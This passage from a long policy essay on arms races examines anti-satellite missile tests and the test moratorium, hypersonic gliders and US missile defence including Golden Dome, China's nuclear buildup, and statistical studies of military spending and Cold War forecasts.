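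Russia's 2021 test continued its Nudol missile program and was not a reply to India's test in March 2019. Nudol had made ten known or suspected flights since 2014, seven of them before India's test. The flights apparently included several attempts to reach a chosen point in space without hitting anything, and striking a real satellite was the next technical step. In *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021), U.S. Space Command accused Russia of "deliberate disregard" for safety in space. The debris endangered seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*.

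The evidence that governments were reacting to their rivals is therefore strongest for the decisions to develop the weapons, in India after 2007 and in Russia by 2009. It is weak for the tests, whose dates depended on engineering, elections and one failed satellite. The weapons' designs provide little evidence either way, because all four interceptors were closely related to missile defence and a government could have wanted them for that purpose alone.

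### The draft treaty of 2008

Russia and China proposed a treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 12 February 2008, two days before the United States announced its plan to shoot down USA-193. It would have banned placing weapons in space and using or threatening force against objects there, but not developing or testing ground-based missiles, so China could have kept the SC-19.

The United States objected to this omission and to the lack of any means of verification. A 2014 revision did not satisfy it either. In 2006, before seeing the draft, the Bush administration had rejected new legal limits on American activity in space, so better drafting alone might not have changed its answer.

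Verification is difficult because many satellites could serve as weapons. The Chinese satellite SJ-21 docked with a dead navigation satellite and, in January 2022, towed it out of the way of working ones. A similar spacecraft could in principle drag a rival's working satellite out of position, and an inspector examining it before launch could not tell which use its owner intended.

### The test moratorium

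In April 2022 the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, promised that the United States would not conduct destructive direct-ascent tests and asked other countries to do the same. Like the test ban Vannevar Bush proposed for the hydrogen bomb, this commitment needs no inspectors, because other countries can track the debris from any violation. The United States also gave up little by making it, since it had already hit satellites in 1985 and 2008 and could keep all its interceptors.

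On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution asking all states to make the same commitment. The resolution, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), calls the commitment an "urgent, initial measure" that could lead to binding agreements. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. Via Satellite (2022) lists the opponents as Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria. SpaceNews reported that India abstained.

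The first nine countries to follow the United States were Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France. Costa Rica and Norway brought the total to 37 in October 2023, according to Secure World Foundation's *Direct ascent antisatellite missile tests*. The total includes every member of the European Union, but none of the other three countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile.

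Russia and China objected that the resolution did not cover the development of anti-satellite weapons or their deployment in space. That omission suited the United States, just as leaving ground-based missiles out of the 2008 draft had suited Russia and China. The moratorium also allows tests in which the missile is meant to miss, and Russia developed Nudol mostly through such tests.

There is no public record of another destructive missile test since November 2021. The moratorium may have contributed, but the four countries also have other reasons not to test. Debris would threaten their own satellites, they have already shown that their missiles work, and they have less damaging ways to attack satellites. Center for Global Security Research (2025) describes China as increasingly interested in "soft-kill" weapons, which disable a satellite without breaking it apart. The foundation's 2026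 report covers 13 countries that are developing ways to interfere with satellites, but finds that only non-destructive methods, such as jamming, are in use in current wars.

The wider competition continues. The Space Force says China has developed the missile it tested in 2007 into an operational weapon. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted "total orbital supremacy" over China and Russia.

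### The alleged Russian nuclear weapon

American officials disclosed in February 2024 that Russia was working on a new anti-satellite weapon. In April they said Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear device. They said Russia had not deployed the weapon, and they published no supporting intelligence. President Putin denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids. On 24 April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, proposed by the United States and Japan, that reaffirmed the ban. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained.

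A nuclear explosion in orbit would destroy nearby satellites at once and leave radiation trapped in the Earth's magnetic field, which would damage others over the following weeks and months. Starfish Prime, an American test at about 400 km in July 1962, disabled several satellites in this way. Today such an explosion would also damage Russian and Chinese satellites.

Stein connects the project to a Russian satellite in an unusual, high-radiation orbit at the edge of low Earth orbit. He thinks that Russia may have used the satellite to test how electronics survive there, and that the satellite has since failed. He describes it as a test of a nuclear-armed satellite, but offers no evidence that it carried a warhead.

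Stein argues that Russian planners want a weapon against very large groups of satellites. A missile can destroy only one satellite at a time, while SpaceX's Starlink network, which Ukrainian forces use, has thousands. He adds that American plans for space-based interceptors have made the problem more urgent. The argument makes military sense and describes a security dilemma. By spreading its communications across thousands of satellites, the United States has made missile attacks on them nearly pointless, which increases the value of a weapon that could destroy many at once.

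The dates weaken the more specific version of this claim. Russia launched the satellite on 5 February 2022, 19 days before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and almost three years before President Trump ordered work on the new interceptors. Neither Starlink's part in the war nor Trump's plan can have started the experiment, though either may have kept the project going. But Starlink had been growing since 2019, and Russian officers had worried about interceptors in space since the 1980s. The Russian military articles that Stein reviews are also indirect evidence. They recommend lasers, jamming and conventional strikes against satellite networks, and he acknowledges that the suspected weapon goes beyond what they discuss.

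## Hypersonic weapons and missile defence since 2001

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which had kept missile defences too small to stop either side from retaliating. The withdrawal took effect six months later. Bush said Americans needed protection from terrorists and hostile smaller states, and that Russia was no longer an enemy.

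Since the United States decided in 2001 to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Russia and China have deployed hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre inside the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. President Putin has said that Russia developed its glider because of the withdrawal. The United States now wants a much larger defence system, the Golden Dome, to stop gliders and other missiles. The view that the 2001 decision started this continuing sequence is only partly right for Russia. American defences gave China a better reason to react than they gave Russia.

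### How a glider flies

A boost-glide weapon starts its flight like a ballistic missile, on a rocket that accelerates it and then drops away. The glider coasts above the atmosphere, re-enters, pulls out of its dive and uses lift from the thin upper air to fly almost level, often for thousands of kilometres, before it dives at its target. A ballistic warhead follows an arc that peaks more than 1,000 km up on a typical intercontinental flight, and it can hardly change course. A hypersonic cruise missile stays in the atmosphere and uses an air-breathing engine, but is unlikely to match a glider's speed or range.

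Gliders are not generally faster than ballistic missiles over the same distance. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, modelled the flights of the HTV-2, an experimental American glider, and a ballistic missile with the same rocket and payload weight. In their model, the glide begins about ten minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at an altitude of 49 km and a speed of 6.1 km a second. Drag slows the glider throughout the glide, and one that starts at 6 km a second loses half its speed over the next 6,000 km. A ballistic missile on its usual high arc arrives slightly later than the glider because its path is longer, but one on a flatter path, known as a depressed trajectory, arrives before the glider.

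A glider also gives more warning than people often suppose. It flies too low for a ground radar to detect it from more than a few hundred kilometres away, but satellites can detect the rocket at launch and then the glider's heat. Tracy and Wright estimate that the older American warning satellites could detect a glider that began at 6 km a second for its first 19 minutes, in which it would cover about three-quarters of its maximum range. Newer satellites could track it almost to the end of its flight.

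The defender's main difficulty is predicting where the glider will go. It can turn far to either side, although each turn reduces its speed and range. The American interceptors built to stop ICBMs hit their targets in space, and the glider can fly beneath them. Interceptors near the glider's target have a better chance, because the glider has usually slowed to less than the speed of a ballistic warhead by the time it arrives. In a later paper, Wright and Tracy found that gliders apparently must maintain their speed throughout the glide to evade defences. A glider is therefore a sensible answer to a national missile defence, but a less certain one to the shorter-range interceptors that protect a base.

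Tracy worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and the calculations describe only one American design. But they agree well with earlier published estimates. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also says that gliders differ from ballistic warheads in their ability to manoeuvre, not their speed.

The table lists the main gliders.

| Weapon | Tests | Entry into service | Position in 2026 |
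|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard: Russia, nuclear, intercontinental | Successes in 2016 and 2018 | December 2019 | 12 missiles with one glider each |
| DF-17: China, 1,500–2,000 km | Glider flights from 2014 | 2020 | In service |
| Orbital glider: China | 2021, over about 35,000 km | None known | Experimental |
| Dark Eagle: United States, conventional, about 2,800 km | Two successful full flights in 2024 | Long delayed | US officers asked in April to send it to the Middle East |

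### Avangard

Putin announced Avangard in March 2018 along with several other nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. American interceptors are built to hit ordinary ballistic warheads, and none of these weapons follows the path of one. The designs therefore support his claim that Russia was responding to missile defence.

The dates give less support to the idea that the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 led Russia to build Avangard. Soviet engineers began work on its predecessor, the Albatros glider, in 1987 in response to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence system that the United States never built. The withdrawal may have rescued an old project rather than started a new one.

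Putin called the withdrawal a mistake at the time but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002 he and Bush signed a treaty to reduce each side's deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. Russia had more than 5,000 such warheads in December 2001 and reported 1,549 in September 2022. The two figures come from treaties with different counting rules, but Russia clearly made deep cuts while the United States was building its defence.

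Russia could make those cuts because the American system was small. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 ICBM interceptors in Alaska and California. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines. If every interceptor destroyed one warhead, more than 1,500 would still get through.

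Avangard adds almost nothing to this force and is a poor use of a missile against the defence the United States actually has. The table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 12 of the gliders among the 1,092 warheads that Russia's ICBMs can carry. Each glider flies on an SS-19 missile that could carry six ordinary warheads instead, so the same 12 missiles could deliver 72 warheads, enough by themselves to exhaust the 44 American interceptors.

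Russia's decision to keep several warheads on each land-based missile mattered much more than Avangard. In 2000 the Russian parliament had approved START II, which would have banned this, only on condition that the ABM Treaty survived, and Russia dropped START II when the United States left the ABM Treaty. Today over 1,000 of Russia's 1,092 land-based warheads are on missiles that carry at least three. This is better evidence of a reaction than Avangard, because the Russians stated the condition before the Americans acted. But START II was already in trouble, since the US Senate had not approved later changes to it, and putting several warheads on one missile is a cheap way to keep up with the number of American warheads.

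Avangard makes more sense as insurance against a larger future American defence. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russian leaders have long seen the American system as a real future risk to their ability to retaliate. The ABM Treaty had limited future American defences as well as existing ones, and nothing replaced those limits. Kristensen and colleagues also mention prestige, a desire for parity with the United States and the weakness of Russia's conventional forces. Some American analysts say Avangard could also be used in a first strike to hit a few critical targets, whether or not they were defended.

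The Avangard programme is still very small nearly seven years after the weapon entered service. Russian strategic nuclear forces, a website run by Podvig, lists an attempted test launch in 2026, probably of Avangard. The Sarmat, a heavy missile that Putin presented in the same speech as Avangard, made its first known successful flight in four years that May. A government that urgently feared for its ability to retaliate would probably have moved faster, although delays have also affected the rest of Russia's nuclear modernisation.

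### China's gliders

The DF-17 can reach American bases in Japan but not the United States. The end of the ABM Treaty does little to explain it, because the treaty limited only defences against long-range missiles. The Congressional Research Service links the DF-17 to China's wish to threaten American forces in the region as those forces' missile defences grow. China could want such a weapon for a war over Taiwan even if the United States had never built an interceptor in Alaska.

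China's 2021 test was more relevant to the defence of the American homeland. A rocket put a glider into orbit, and the glider came down before completing a circuit of the Earth. The Soviet Union had deployed an orbital nuclear weapon without a glider in 1969. A weapon of this kind can approach the United States over the South Pole, while many American warning radars watch the northern routes. Enough ordinary ICBMs could also overwhelm America's 44 interceptors, but China did not have many in 2021.

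According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts think China's gliders are meant to counter two American threats. The United States might destroy much of China's nuclear force with accurate conventional missiles, including hypersonic ones, and then use interceptors against any missiles China launched in return. Chinese planners therefore have to consider American offensive and defensive weapons together.

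### Forty-four interceptors and a small arsenal

The same American defence looks very different to Russia and China. Suppose an American first strike destroys 90 per cent of a country's long-range warheads, and the United States fires four interceptors at each surviving warhead and always hits it. Its 44 interceptors can then stop 11 warheads. The table counts each Chinese missile as carrying one warhead.

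| Force | Warheads able to reach the continental United States | Survivors | Survivors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2026 | About 1,600 | 160 | 149 |
| China, early 2000s | About 20 | 2 | 0 |
| China, 2025 | About 100 | 10 | 0 |
| China with 300 more such missiles | About 400 | 40 | 29 |

The 2025 figure comes from *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* (Ellis 2025), which cites a congressional commission's estimate that nearly 100 Chinese ICBMs could reach the continental United States. The calculation favours the attacker because it assumes that the attack destroys 90 per cent of the missiles and that the interceptors are perfect, and no American president could count on either. But a Chinese planner who has to assume the worst cannot rule out both happening. A few dozen interceptors could therefore matter to China, though they would make almost no difference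 to Russia.

The table also shows that China has a reason to build several hundred missiles. Three hundred more would turn a force that might fail to retaliate at all into one that could destroy many cities. Gliders are another solution, because the 44 interceptors cannot reach them once they are gliding.

### The growth of China's arsenal

China did begin to build such a force. It had about 220 warheads in 2020, little changed from previous decades, according to *China's misunderstood nuclear expansion* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023). That year it started work on three fields of silos for more than 300 ICBMs. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) now puts the stockpile at about 620 warheads, nearly three times the 2020 figure.

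This estimate is uncertain because Kristensen and colleagues can reach a total above 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, and nobody outside China knows how many silos hold missiles. The Pentagon said in 2025 that the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s and was growing more slowly, but still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Since 2023 its reports have left out an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035, which would be less than half the present American stockpile.

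In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023) looked for China's motives in Chinese-language writing on strategy. They call the dilemma "entangled" because conventional and nuclear weapons both contribute to it. Chinese strategists increasingly believe that American non-nuclear weapons threaten China's nuclear forces. They also worry that the United States might use a few nuclear weapons in a regional war, because the regional conventional balance has shifted and the Americans have developed lower-yield nuclear weapons.

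Fravel and colleagues found little evidence that China had given up its old strategy of keeping only enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. They think it is changing its forces so that it can still retaliate. It relies partly on conventional means of attacking American missile defences, including cyber weapons, electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons. Countering those defences gives China a further reason to want the anti-satellite missiles it has tested since 2005.

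The evidence fits the spiral model, in which a rival arms from fear, but it comes from Chinese strategists rather than records of the leadership's decisions. Writers in China have little freedom to say that their government wants more nuclear weapons to coerce its neighbours. The government has barely acknowledged the silo fields, so there is no detailed official explanation to compare with the strategists' account.

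American officials have seen the same silos as a sign of ambition. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, suggested that hundreds of ICBMs would give China the ability to strike first, whatever its intentions. Fravel and colleagues reply that Americans who infer motives from weapons alone tend to assume that China thinks as they do. Nearly all Chinese warheads are probably stored away from their missiles, which also counts against an immediate plan to strike first, although the Pentagon expects China to keep more of them ready for use.

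Interceptors alone do not easily explain the timing of China's buildup. The United States deployed its first ones in Alaska in 2004 and reached 44 in 2017, yet China's arsenal hardly grew until 2020. Chinese planners may have been worried about future American defences. In November 2020 the US Navy destroyed a test target resembling an ICBM with a newer version of the missile it had used against a satellite in 2008, and it could put many of these missiles on ships. But China had begun building the silos before that test.

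Political motives may explain why China expanded its nuclear arsenal when it did. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, warned in *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense* (Zhao, 2020) that the dispute over defences would probably fuel Chinese modernisation if nobody addressed Beijing's concerns. He thought clearing up misperceptions on both sides might help prevent an arms race. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024), he put more weight on politics. He argued that Chinese leaders had come to see a larger arsenal as a source of general strength against a hostile United States, and that Chinese officials wanted to stabilise the political relationship before discussing nuclear weapons.

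If Zhao's later account is right, an American promise to stop at 44 interceptors would not alone have kept China at 220 warheads. It would have left American conventional missiles in place, which the strategists also feared. But American defences probably influenced the size of the expansion, because they make a small force much riskier and allow Chinese officials who want a large one to present it as the minimum needed for retaliation.

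### The American programme

In the early 2000s the Pentagon wanted to be able to hit distant targets quickly without using nuclear weapons, including defended sites deep inside an enemy's territory. It called this aim conventional prompt global strike. The United States began its work on gliders for this purpose, not in response to another country's gliders. The HTV-2, which Tracy and Wright used as their model, came out of this effort. It flew in 2010 and 2011, and both times engineers lost contact with it within minutes.

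Pentagon officials have since cited Russian and Chinese progress as a reason for urgency and shifted most of the money to shorter-range weapons for regional wars. *America's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (Feickert and M'Bai, 2026) describes Dark Eagle, the Army's glider, as meant for urgent and heavily defended targets. The Navy and Air Force have their own programmes. None of the American gliders is known to carry a nuclear warhead, so they have to be more accurate than Russia's and China's nuclear gliders, which makes them harder to build.

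The Pentagon asked for $3.2 billion for hypersonic weapons for the 2021 financial year, $3.8 billion for 2022 and $4.7 billion for 2023. The request reached $6.9 billion for 2025, then fell to $3.9 billion for 2026, and the Pentagon gave no total for 2027. The requests rose after Russia deployed Avangard and China deployed the DF-17, as one would expect if the United States was reacting to those weapons, but they fell while both countries were still developing gliders.

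An American glider cannot shoot down a Russian or Chinese one, so the rivals' weapons do not in themselves create a military need to match them. Tracy and Wright attribute the American effort partly to the Pentagon's habits. Drawing on earlier studies of the department, they argue that its officials try to avoid falling behind an enemy in any class of weapon and to prevent cuts to their budget. They think this also helps exaggerated claims about gliders to survive. The Pentagon makes a separate military argument that a fast, manoeuvring missile might get through Chinese air defences when an aircraft could not, but this argument depends on China's defences rather than its gliders.

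The evidence mostly supports those who think Russia and China are responding to American missile defences and would want gliders whether or not the United States had any. The three countries have built similar weapons largely for different reasons. If the United States had given up gliders but continued with missile defence, the other two would probably not have stopped, though China might have been less afraid of a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. Many analysts call the development of these weapons an arms race, but in 2020 Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded American nuclear forces, would say only that there was "a competition, just like any other military competition".

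### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a defence against missiles of every kind from any adversary, including Russia and China. Until then the United States had said it relied on nuclear deterrence, not interceptors, against Russia's long-range missiles. Moscow and Beijing had long suspected that the United States would expand its limited missile defence, and the order made expansion official policy. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, which would attack missiles soon after launch, before they could release warheads or a glider.

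In 2026 the Pentagon described a more modest programme. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said in September that it would give priority to defending against attacks by smaller hostile states and surprise strikes meant to kill national leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems. The second, due by 2035, would use new technology such as lasers and other directed-energy weapons.

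Guetlein had put the cost at $185 billion over ten years. In May the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for Congress, estimated that a different system, able to carry out the whole of Trump's order, would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. It also concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm even that system.

The orbital interceptors are still at an early stage. Twelve contractors passed the first of four milestones in the summer of 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. On 1 December Militarnyi's *Pentagon Excludes SpaceX from Golden Dome Interceptor Competition* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had excluded SpaceX and four other companies from parts of the competition. Contracts for a full network would follow only if Guetlein's office judged it feasible. Congress provided $5.6 billion for the interceptors in 2025, but a further $18 billion that Trump requested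 for Golden Dome in 2027 now looks unlikely to pass.

In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, Lamb and Grego (2026) argue that even an unfinished defence can provoke rivals, because they react to what they think it might become, and a huge budget and an ambitious goal are enough to alarm them. Lamb and Grego expect Russia and China to add warheads and to develop more gliders, orbital weapons and ways of attacking satellites. They also think no effective defence against long-range missiles is in prospect, so in their view Americans would face more weapons without gaining protection.

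Guetlein's narrower aims do not fully resolve this concern. A network of orbital interceptors built against North Korea would also pass over Russia and China, and a later government could add to it. Johnson's government had the same problem in 1967, when it said its thin missile defence was aimed only at China. Having no defence would also carry risk, because North Korea has tested ICBMs since 2017 and a small system has some chance of stopping a few of them.

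### The Russian and Chinese responses

China objected to the Golden Dome as soon as Trump presented the plan in May 2025. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said it had "clear offensive implications". Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov at first called it "a sovereign matter" for the United States, according to TRT World's *China reckons US 'Golden Dome' plan risks space militarisation*. By January 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, was calling it highly provocative. On 20 May Putin and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, and their governments declared that the project posed "an obvious threat to strategic stability". Reuters' *US 'Golden Dome' plan is threat to stability, say China and Russia* (2026) also reported that they criticised Washington for letting New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expire that February.

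Russia's actions have so far been milder than its words. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent now that the treaty has expired. Its bombers could be ready within days, but changing the warheads on all its ICBMs could take several years. In 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the treaty expired. The United States turned the offer down, but Moscow has said it will observe the limits for now. It has both a reason and the legal freedom to add warheads, so its restraint suggests that missile defence does not automatically produce more of them. Russia may be waiting to see whether Congress pays for the orbital interceptors, and its war in Ukraine leaves it with little money to spare.

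China's expansion cannot be a response to the Golden Dome, because work on the silos began almost five years before Trump's order. But the expansion, which American defences had helped to encourage, gave the United States a reason to let New START, its treaty with Russia, lapse. American critics of extending the treaty argued that the United States had to be free of its limits to deal with China. China still refuses to join nuclear arms talks between the United States and Russia, and Russia supports its refusal.

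## What budgets, forecasts and statistical studies show

The weapons programmes described so far are famous partly because people saw a spiral in them, so they may not be typical. Researchers have looked more systematically by comparing old forecasts with what a rival later built and by testing Richardson's equations on military budgets. They have found some evidence that neighbouring countries react to each other's spending, but little evidence that American and Soviet forces rose together.

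### Fifty-one forecasts of Soviet forces

After the missile gap, many American critics of the arms race argued that the United States habitually overestimated Soviet forces and then built too much in response. Wohlstetter, in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), checked whether the overestimates had continued. He searched the US defence secretary's annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972, including newly declassified figures, for every long-range prediction of Soviet missiles and bombers that he could compare with actual numbers by mid-1972. He left out predictions that covered only launchers already under construction. He preferred the statements to intelligence estimates because the secretary used them to justify American programmes. The secretary had also said his high figures exceeded the highest in the intelligence estimates.

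Each prediction gave a low and a high figure. The table compares the high figure and the midpoint with the number the Soviet Union had in service on the date the prediction covered.

| Soviet force | Predictions | Midpoint too high | High figure too high | Average midpoint, as share of actual | Average high figure, as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% | 80% |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% | 84% |
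| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% | 98% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% | 87% |
| All | 51 | 2 | 9 | – | – |

These percentages make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the launchers already existed or were under construction when the forecasts were made. Wohlstetter therefore also compared the predicted additions with the actual ones. On average, the Soviet Union added three times as many ICBMs as the midpoint prediction and twice as many submarine missiles.

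He thought officials had overcorrected after the embarrassment of the missile gap. Many Americans also believed that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an enemy, and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. In April 1965, when the Soviet Union had roughly that number, McNamara said there was no sign that it wanted a force as large as the American one. Within about two years it had 570 ICBMs.

The 51 predictions repeat some of the same mistakes, because officials forecast the same forces year after year and kept their earlier assumptions. Almost half the predictions concern bombers, where the usual error was to expect the Soviet Union to retire old aircraft that it kept. The missile predictions are better evidence because they concern new construction.

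Wohlstetter also argued that overestimating a threat need not lead to a build-up. McNamara had rejected a heavy missile defence because he expected the Soviet Union to overwhelm it. In the early 1950s, the United States spent heavily on air defences partly because analysts underestimated the threat, assuming that ICBMs would not matter until the late 1960s. In Richardson's equations, a larger threat always produces a larger response, but a real government may give up an aim that has become too expensive.

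### What the United States spent

Wohlstetter's second article, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, examined American budgets. In 1974 dollars, the United States spent more than $19 billion on long-range nuclear forces and defences against them in each of three peak years between 1956 and 1961. Spending then fell by an average of about 8 per cent a year from 1961, reaching $6.77 billion in 1974. Soviet spending on such forces rose over the same period, roughly in line with the Soviet economy. Wohlstetter concluded that the two countries were rivals but not in a race, since they were moving in opposite directions.

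Much of the American saving came from retiring old weapons. The Air Force had nearly 1,500 B-47 medium bombers in 1956 and later scrapped them all. The number of air defence aircraft and missiles fell from over 8,000 in 1959 to less than a seventh of that in 1972. Wohlstetter drew on the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had argued in 1958 that better weapons let a government move money around instead of spending more.

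The total explosive power of American weapons also fell, from a peak two and a half times the 1972 level. The number of offensive warheads rose by about half from 1958–60 to 1972, but their average power fell by more than three-quarters. However, Wohlstetter's count ends in 1972, soon after the United States began deploying MIRVs, and the number of warheads kept rising afterwards.

A falling budget is also weak evidence that a country is ignoring its rival. If a government buys 1,000 missiles out of fear, it spends heavily for a few years and much less once they are in their silos. Soviet planners in 1970 had to worry about the missiles the United States had already built, whatever it was then spending.

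### The replies to Wohlstetter

The journal *Foreign Policy* printed several comments on the first article alongside Wohlstetter's second. Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, and Jeremy Stone, an arms control advocate, said he had argued against a claim that no serious analyst made, that the United States always overestimated. They thought Americans tended to make three mistakes with a new Soviet weapon. Americans were slow to believe that Soviet scientists could develop it, too quick to assume that factories could then mass-produce it, and surprised when production went on for so long. Wohlstetter had measured only the last mistake.

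Their stronger objection was that he had counted missiles and bombers and left out the forecasts that had justified the most disputed American programmes:

- In 1967 McNamara told Congress to plan on the assumption that the Soviet Union would have missile defences around its major cities by the early 1970s. It never built one outside Moscow. Halperin and Stone thought this forecast was at least the stated reason for American MIRVs.
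- He also predicted that China might deploy a significant number of ICBMs from the mid-1970s, which was the argument for the thin American missile defence. In 1974 the defence secretary was still expecting only 20 to 30 by the end of the decade.
- In 1970 Melvin Laird, by then defence secretary, warned that the Soviet Union could have its first MIRVs by mid-1971. In 1974 it was still testing them. Laird's warning supported the Safeguard missile defence system.

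Halperin and Stone also pointed out that officials could make a small threat look large by choosing which secrets to release, so the public debate may not have been calm even when the classified forecast was low.

Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official in the 1960s, recalled an estimate that the Soviet Union would deploy some 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. It deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. The Americans had chosen multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) partly to get past the expected defence. Nitze believed that Soviet leaders then dropped the planned defence because it could not stop so many warheads. He gave no Soviet evidence for this, though the cut in the Moscow system from 128 launchers to 64 is consistent with it.

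Joseph Alsop, the journalist who coined the phrase "missile gap", thought the accuracy of forecasts was the wrong test. He said that in October 1960 about 30 per cent of American intelligence analysts still feared a gap, and compared doing nothing to playing Russian roulette with three of ten chambers loaded. Alsop was treating the share of analysts who feared a gap as the probability that one existed, but his basic point, as in the two-player example, was that a government may reasonably arm against something it thinks unlikely if a mistake could be fatal.

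The forecasts were too low for missile launchers and too high for missile defences and MIRVs. Wohlstetter refuted the claim that American forecasts were generally exaggerated, but he never tested the narrower claim that exaggerated fears of a Soviet defence helped to produce American MIRVs.

### Testing Richardson's equations

Economists and political scientists have tried to measure reactions directly. They usually rewrite Richardson's equations in yearly steps:

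x(t) − x(t − 1) = ay(t − 1) − mx(t − 1) + g + e(t)

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' military budgets, *t* is the year, and *e* covers whatever the equation leaves out. The researcher uses a statistical program to find the values of *a*, *m* and *g* that best fit the record, then does the same for the other country. If *a* is clearly above zero and stays about the same across periods, the first country seems to be reacting to the second. Many researchers add national income to the equation, since richer countries can afford more weapons.

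Richardson tested his theory on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew at an accelerating rate, as the theory allowed. But Smith (2020) explains in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that the same growth could come from pressures inside each country, or from two countries reacting to a third. Researchers can also try different measures, periods and equations until one version supports what they already believed.

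During the Cold War, American and Soviet budgets were an obvious subject for tests of whether rivals react to each other's military spending. Smith writes that most surveys of the field, including his own with Dunne, *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007), find only limited evidence of stable reactions between rivals.

India and Pakistan had seemed to be an exception. Their military spending, in constant dollars, fitted a Richardson process fairly well from 1962 to 1997. The relation then seemed to break down at about the time both countries tested nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons may have made it less important to match a rival's conventional spending, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused the change.

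*Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) uses another method to study the same two budgets. Two series are cointegrated if they tend to return to a long-run relation after drifting apart, and the cointegration is asymmetric if that tendency depends on the direction of the drift. This pattern is compatible with an arms race, but the paper notes that earlier tests on rival countries had found little evidence of a clear-cut arms race.

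Results for other countries are mixed too. The tests in *Arms races in the developing world* (2002) suggest that some pairs of supposed rivals were racing while others set their budgets independently.

The strongest statistical evidence that countries react to each other's military spending comes from comparisons across many countries. Collier and Hoeffler, in *Military expenditure*, used global data for 1960 to 1999 and found that a country's spending depends strongly on its neighbours'. They estimated that when one country raises its spending for reasons of its own, the reactions that follow leave both its spending and its neighbour's higher by more than twice the initial increase. In Richardson's equations with *m* = *n* = 1, an effect this large would require *a* and *b* each to be about 0.78 or more, which is a strong reaction but still below the value of 1 at which spending would grow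 without limit. But neighbours also share wars, rebellions and enemies, which can raise several budgets at once. The estimate is also an average, so it cannot show how any particular pair behaves.

### Why budgets are a poor measure

A country's total military budget doesn't show how much it spends on the weapons that matter most to a rival. The United States could answer a Soviet missile defence with MIRVs and still spend less overall by cutting its bomber force. Sheikh and Aslam, in *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?*, point out that the usual model treats each country as a single actor with a single kind of weapon. The same amount of money also buys different amounts of military strength in different countries, and a study's results can change with the exchange rate a researcher uses to compare budgets.

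Two rivals' budgets can also grow together without either reacting to the other. Suppose two countries each spend 5 per cent of national income on their armed forces, and both economies grow by 3 per cent a year. After 20 years both budgets are about 81 per cent larger and perfectly correlated, although neither government has responded to the other. Dividing spending by national income removes this problem, but two governments may still raise their shares together for a common reason, such as a regional war.

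The main difficulty in testing for preemptive development is that states act on expectations. American spending in 1961 was partly a response to Soviet missiles that did not exist, so a researcher who used the real number of Soviet missiles would miss the reaction. A correct forecast can mislead the researcher just as much. If the United States expects new Soviet missiles in five years and starts to build now, its spending rises first, and the Soviet Union appears to be reacting to it. A common method, the Granger causality test, checks only whether one series helps to predict another. Smith and Dunne, in *Military expenditure and granger causality*, call this a specific but quite limited question. Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000), in *The econometrics of arms races*, list expectations among the main difficulties in estimating arms race models.

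Therefore, neither a weak statistical result nor a strong correlation is good evidence of whether there is a spiral in one type of weapon.

### The 2021 review of American restraint

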